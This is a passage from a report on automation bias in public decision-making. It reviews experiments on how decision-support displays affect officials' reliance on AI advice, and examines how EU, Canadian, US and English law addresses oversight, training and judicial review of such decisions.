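- Students with the tool noticed 17 of 18 mismatches between the amount requested and the amount in the original complaint. Students without it noticed 11.
- In cases with a defect serious enough to prevent judgment, the tool raised the number rejected only from eight to nine out of 11.
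- Students with the tool found 12 of 19 faults in the evidence for the debtor's address, one fewer than students without it.

Part of the difference may come from the time limit. After ten minutes, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied. If unaided students ran out of time more often, the website would have recorded some defects they never looked for as missed.

The trial also cannot show that the citations helped, because the comparison group had no tool. Students might have done as well with only the tool's verdicts, since the tool alone was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement. Students with the tool did slightly better than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, which suggests that they were not just copying it, but Worledge and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. To isolate the effect of citations, a court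 would need a third group that saw the same verdicts without quotations.

### Warnings and withheld advice

An on-screen warning is easy to add, but there is little evidence that a general one is enough. Jain and colleagues put warnings in several places on every version of their assistant, telling workers that the evidence could mislead and that the predicted rating could be wrong. People who saw the full output still followed its mistakes. The experiment could not measure the warnings' effect because no version omitted them.

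In a study by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), 93 people used an AI dashboard to choose between job candidates. According to Romeo and Conti, participants who knew that the system could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and those who checked more made better decisions. Emphasising participants' responsibility for the decision had no significant effect on checking. The people who checked most may have been more careful to begin with, so the link between checking and accuracy does not show how much the warning improved decisions.

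A warning that appears on every case doesn't help the official tell which cases to doubt, so she may reasonably stop reading it. A warning would be more useful if it appeared only on cases that resemble past errors. In Colorado, for example, the screen could have reminded workers of the ninety-day rule whenever they recorded that a claimant was staying with a relative. Warnings can also discourage officials from disagreeing with the advice, as the one about recorded changes may have done in Polish job centres.

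Software could instead withhold its verdict when it is likely to be wrong, but this works only if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In the fact-checking study, the AI's confidence did this fairly well. On the low-confidence sentences, the majority view of several unaided workers was right 71.3 per cent of the time, about 11 points more than the AI. Jain and colleagues gave these sentences to workers who were shown evidence and let the AI decide the rest. Together, the workers and the AI were right on 91.3 per cent of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone.

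The same division of work helped much less in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), where sending low-confidence questions to people raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The questions ranged from scientific knowledge to detecting deception, and the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. An agency would have to check its own program's confidence scores on closed files before using them to decide what staff see.

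Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's own 37.7 per cent. The gain came mostly from questions the AI got right. On those it got wrong, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so a second option may not help people see that the first is wrong.

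A program's low confidence is not always a good reason to hide its advice. In the food-stamp experiment, even a weak chatbot would have helped with hard questions, because caseworkers rarely knew the answers. Leaving the space for advice blank can also cause omission errors, as happened when the aid in Skitka's simulator gave no prompt. If a program withholds its advice, it should display a notice that it has made no recommendation and that the official has to check the file.

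### The cost in time

No public officials took part in the experiments on cognitive forcing, evidence-only displays, arguments for and against, or the court tool. Officials would know their own rules better than most of these participants did, but many would have less time. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend an average of about four minutes on each default judgment, and the files are about 55 pages long.

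Whether a slower display is worth using depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the German experiment, the median time to report a post with correct AI help was about 236 seconds when the display gave arguments on each side and 204 seconds when it gave a single suggestion. Over 100 cases, the extra 32 seconds would add up to about 53 minutes. The table shows what an office would gain from the extra time at the accuracy rates in the experiment.

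| Wrong recommendations per 100 cases | Errors prevented | Errors added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 40 | 11 | 3 | 8 |

The estimate of added errors depends on the 4.7-point difference on correct advice being real, which Sekwenz and colleagues could not establish. If the difference was due to chance, the slower display would also prevent about four errors in the first row without adding others. Even so, the case for the slower display is much stronger at appeals, where wrong decisions are more common than among first applications. Hearing officers also have fewer cases than caseworkers and more time for each.

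Citations are easier to justify in a busy office because they can save time. The savings that Worledge and colleagues report imply that an unaided student spent roughly 5.8 minutes on the seven requirements in a case, and a student with the tool about 4.3. Even the shorter time is slightly more than the court's attorneys have. If the court used the faster reviews to give each attorney more cases, the attorneys would have no more time than before to open and check the citations.

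## What the law requires of officials and their training

Agencies have mostly been free to choose how their software presents advice and how they train the staff who use it. The European Union has begun to limit that freedom with a law that mentions automation bias by name, and Canada and the United States have set training rules for their federal agencies. Where no such rule applies, a person harmed by an official who deferred to software has to rely on older principles of administrative law, which courts developed for officials who deferred to other people.

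### Decisions that are only partly automated

European law used to concentrate on decisions that computers made alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they seriously affect someone. The article does not cover decision-support systems, according to the University of Hagen's *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem*, which describes a research project led by law professor Hannah Ruschemeier. Ruschemeier (2023) points out that widespread use of these systems, for example in benefits administration, increases the number of people affected.

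Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue in *Automation bias in public administration* that the law's division between fully automated and human decisions is untenable. Legal systems rely on the human to make a decision fair and accurate, but someone who adopts whatever the computer recommends doesn't make it fairer or more accurate. Under this division, the profiles in Polish job centres were human decisions, even though by one count counsellors changed fewer than one in 100 of them.

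In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. If the same reasoning applies to public offices, Article 22 is more likely to cover a score the more officials defer to it. A claimant would still have to show how heavily officials relied on the score.

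### The AI Act's three duties

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. A public authority can be either, under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Three articles bear on automation bias:

- **Article 14** tells providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it.
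- **Article 26** tells deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the words of the European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024).
- **Article 4** tells providers and deployers of any AI system to support their staff's AI literacy.

The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and many of those used in policing, asylum and the courts. Some older software may fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act defines AI systems as those that infer how to produce their outputs. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, as Colorado's benefits software did. A European agency using similar software might have no duties under the Act, although its staff could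 defer to the software just as much.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14's reference to automation bias is the first explicit mention of a cognitive bias in EU law. It is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are probably subject to others. The term was already in the European Commission's draft of April 2021, and the legislative history barely explains why it was included.

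### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened the literacy duty in Article 4. The article originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy as far as they could. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the preamble, the old duty was a burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The new wording also applies to public bodies, although that burden is a poor reason to relax the duty for a national benefits agency.

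The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it postponed them.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight (Articles 14 and 26) for listed uses such as benefits and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Oversight for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

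The last row could matter most to the people in this report. If a benefits office starts using a risk score in November 2027 and the score's design stays the same, the office could wait until August 2030 to meet the training requirement in Article 26. The preamble extends the grace period to further copies of the same model, so a second office could install the score in 2029 and also wait.

The delay was partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were not ready. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias, and the standard-setters now have more time to do that.

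### Whether a duty of awareness can be enforced

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act gives the duty of awareness to the wrong party, or at least to too few parties. Only the provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs in the deployer's office. Its causes include software design, but also motivation and organisational factors such as caseworkers' workloads, which a provider can't reduce by putting a warning in the manual.

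Article 26 could fill some of this gap. A regulator might argue that a counsellor with five minutes per interview lacks "the necessary support", or that an official who needs three signatures to override lacks "authority". But the article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources, and an agency would surely rely on that in its defence.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that bias is hard to prove. To show that an overseer was biased, a regulator has to know what an unbiased one would have decided, and for many decisions nobody can establish that. A regulator can work out the right food-stamp deduction, but would find it much harder to establish whether an unbiased overseer would have left a child at home.

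Awareness is easier to check, but only because so little satisfies the requirement. A provider could add a paragraph on automation bias to the instructions, and an overseer could recite it and still approve a wrong figure. Short lessons on a system's limits have not reliably made people better at spotting its errors.

The tests Langer, Lazar and Baum propose, which use cases with known answers, would give a regulator better evidence. A poor result would be more relevant to Article 14's general requirement that people can oversee the system effectively than to the awareness duty. It would not prove a breach of that duty, because people can know about a bias and still have it.

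Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. A rule could set a maximum rate of over-reliance, measured on test files. It would also need a maximum rate of under-reliance.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. It covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them, so it avoids the division that Ruschemeier and Hondrich criticise. A questionnaire places each system at one of four impact levels. Under the text as amended in 2023, the training requirements rose with the level:

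| Impact level | Training | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | May be automated |
| 2 | Documentation on the system's design and functions | May be automated |
| 3 | Documentation and completed courses | A human |
| 4 | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion | A human |

These rules are more specific than the EU's, and an auditor could check compliance quickly, but would learn only who had finished the course. The levels also reflect how much a decision affects people, which is a sensible basis for deciding how much to spend on training but a poor guide to how likely staff are to defer to an automated system.

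In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave US federal agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The practices include training people to interpret the system's output and manage its risks, providing suitable human oversight, and giving those affected a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing.

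The memorandum governs federal agencies, so it covers immigration officers and the hearing officers who decide Social Security appeals. It does not apply to the state eligibility workers, county screeners and state judges who took part in most of the American studies above. Their training depends on state law and local policy.

### Surrendered discretion and ignored evidence

Even without a statute on AI, courts can sometimes overturn a decision in which an official deferred to an automated system. Judicial review examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether the judge would have made the same decision. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) identify several existing grounds in English law for challenging such decisions. When they wrote, no court had applied these grounds to automation bias.

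One ground for quashing a decision is fettering, which means that an official who has discretion fails to use it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An official who refuses every claim that the software flags is in a similar position.

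Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) argue in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that automation bias can also lead to improper delegation. Parliament may give a power to a minister, who can usually act through departmental staff. If those staff uncritically follow a purchased algorithm, they may have handed the decision to a software company that has no legal power to make it. Zerilli and colleagues think such reliance "probably" breaks the law. They also looked at four policy areas in six countries and found that due process problems caused by automation bias had not become a major concern in any of them.

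Both arguments apply only if the official had discretion. A worker applying Colorado's ninety-day rule on homelessness has none to give up, so if the computer gets the rule wrong, the claimant's better argument is that the decision misapplied the law.

An official must also consider the evidence the law makes relevant. If a caseworker relies on a risk score without considering the medical report in the file, the claimant can challenge that omission. Using a score for a decision it was not designed to support may also be unlawful, because the official has considered something irrelevant.

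The duty of inquiry also covers evidence that is not yet in the file. In a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, the House of Lords held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to find the relevant information. Of all the grounds, this one comes closest to addressing automation bias. But the standard is fairly low, because courts generally let officials decide how much inquiry is enough.

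### The duty to give reasons

The reasons an official gives for a decision can reveal that they ignored the evidence. *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 decision on welfare hearings, requires decision-makers to state their reasons and the evidence they relied on. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and court decisions require them in many situations.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. People seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer what role a high-risk system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The postponed parts of the Act determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how far anyone can use this right before December 2027.

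In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied similar ideas to a risk score. Eric Loomis objected that the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool, before sentencing him. The court allowed judges to use such scores but not to let them determine the sentence. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and the report containing the score must include a warning about the score's limitations. These requirements resemble what Citron wanted from hearing officers.

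Loomis lost his challenge to the sentence. The judge had said he used the score to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may well have been right, but a judge who had been swayed by the score could sincerely have said the same. A duty to give reasons works better against officials who have no reasons to give than against those who accept the score first and then find facts to support it.

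### Proving deference in a single case

Kazim and Tomlinson distinguish cases that depend on proving automation bias from cases that do not. If the official overlooked a relevant document, the claimant can show that from the decision without explaining why it happened. Cases are harder when the alleged fault is deference to the automated output itself, as in a system where everyone flagged as high-risk gets an adverse decision.

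Officials rarely admit that they simply followed a computer's output, so Kazim and Tomlinson expect the evidence to come from patterns across many decisions. Showing such a pattern requires detailed data, which the agency may not have collected and the claimant may not be able to get.

Even good data may not show that a recommendation caused the error in one person's case. Suppose half of an agency's officials adopt a wrong recommendation, and 30 per cent would have made the same mistake without seeing it. The recommendation then accounts for about 20 of every 50 wrong decisions. A claimant who received a wrong decision can therefore show only a 40 per cent chance that the recommendation caused it, which is below the usual civil standard of "more likely than not".

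Records of how the official handled the file would help more. A log might show that she approved the recommendation after 20 seconds without opening the pay slip. That would support a claim that she made no proper inquiry, whatever she was thinking. Claimants therefore have reason to ask for such logs, and agencies have reason to keep them so they can defend careful decisions.

### Green's objection to human oversight

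The rules above assume that a suitably trained official can catch the computer's mistakes. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a computer, some required officials to keep the discretion to override the computer, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. Officials defer to wrong advice, override right advice, and do not reliably improve with explanations or training.

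He also argues that the policies do harm. An agency can justify a tool that is too inaccurate or controversial to use alone by promising that an official will check it. If the tool then hurts someone, the official takes the blame instead of the managers who bought it and the company that built it. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia offer a similar reassurance about their benefits software, though that does not show that their tools are bad.

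Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review and approve the justification before the agency adopted the tool.

The strongest evidence against the first part of Green's argument comes from Allegheny County, where child-welfare staff resisted scores that were wrongly low. This suggests that people can provide some oversight when they have independent information. Zerilli and colleagues also report signs that accountability can counteract some automation bias, as can warning judges that risk tools have low accuracy, at least in simulations. Green can accept all of this because he asks agencies to show that oversight works in their own case, which some could do.

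Zerilli and colleagues draw a different conclusion from human weakness, recommending that people be barred from interfering with a machine's output where the machine is clearly better at that part of a task. Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges' overrides were no better than random gives this some support. But the recommendation is hard to reconcile with the law that Zerilli and colleagues describe, because an official who may not change the output cannot exercise discretion over it. The recommendation is safest for work that involves no discretion, such as adding up a claimant's wages.

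The remaining disagreement is largely about who must produce evidence, and when. The AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it and to describe their arrangements for human oversight, but does not require them to show that those arrangements catch errors. Green's stricter rule would block some bad tools, but it would also block helpful ones at agencies that cannot afford the research or have too few officials for a reliable trial.
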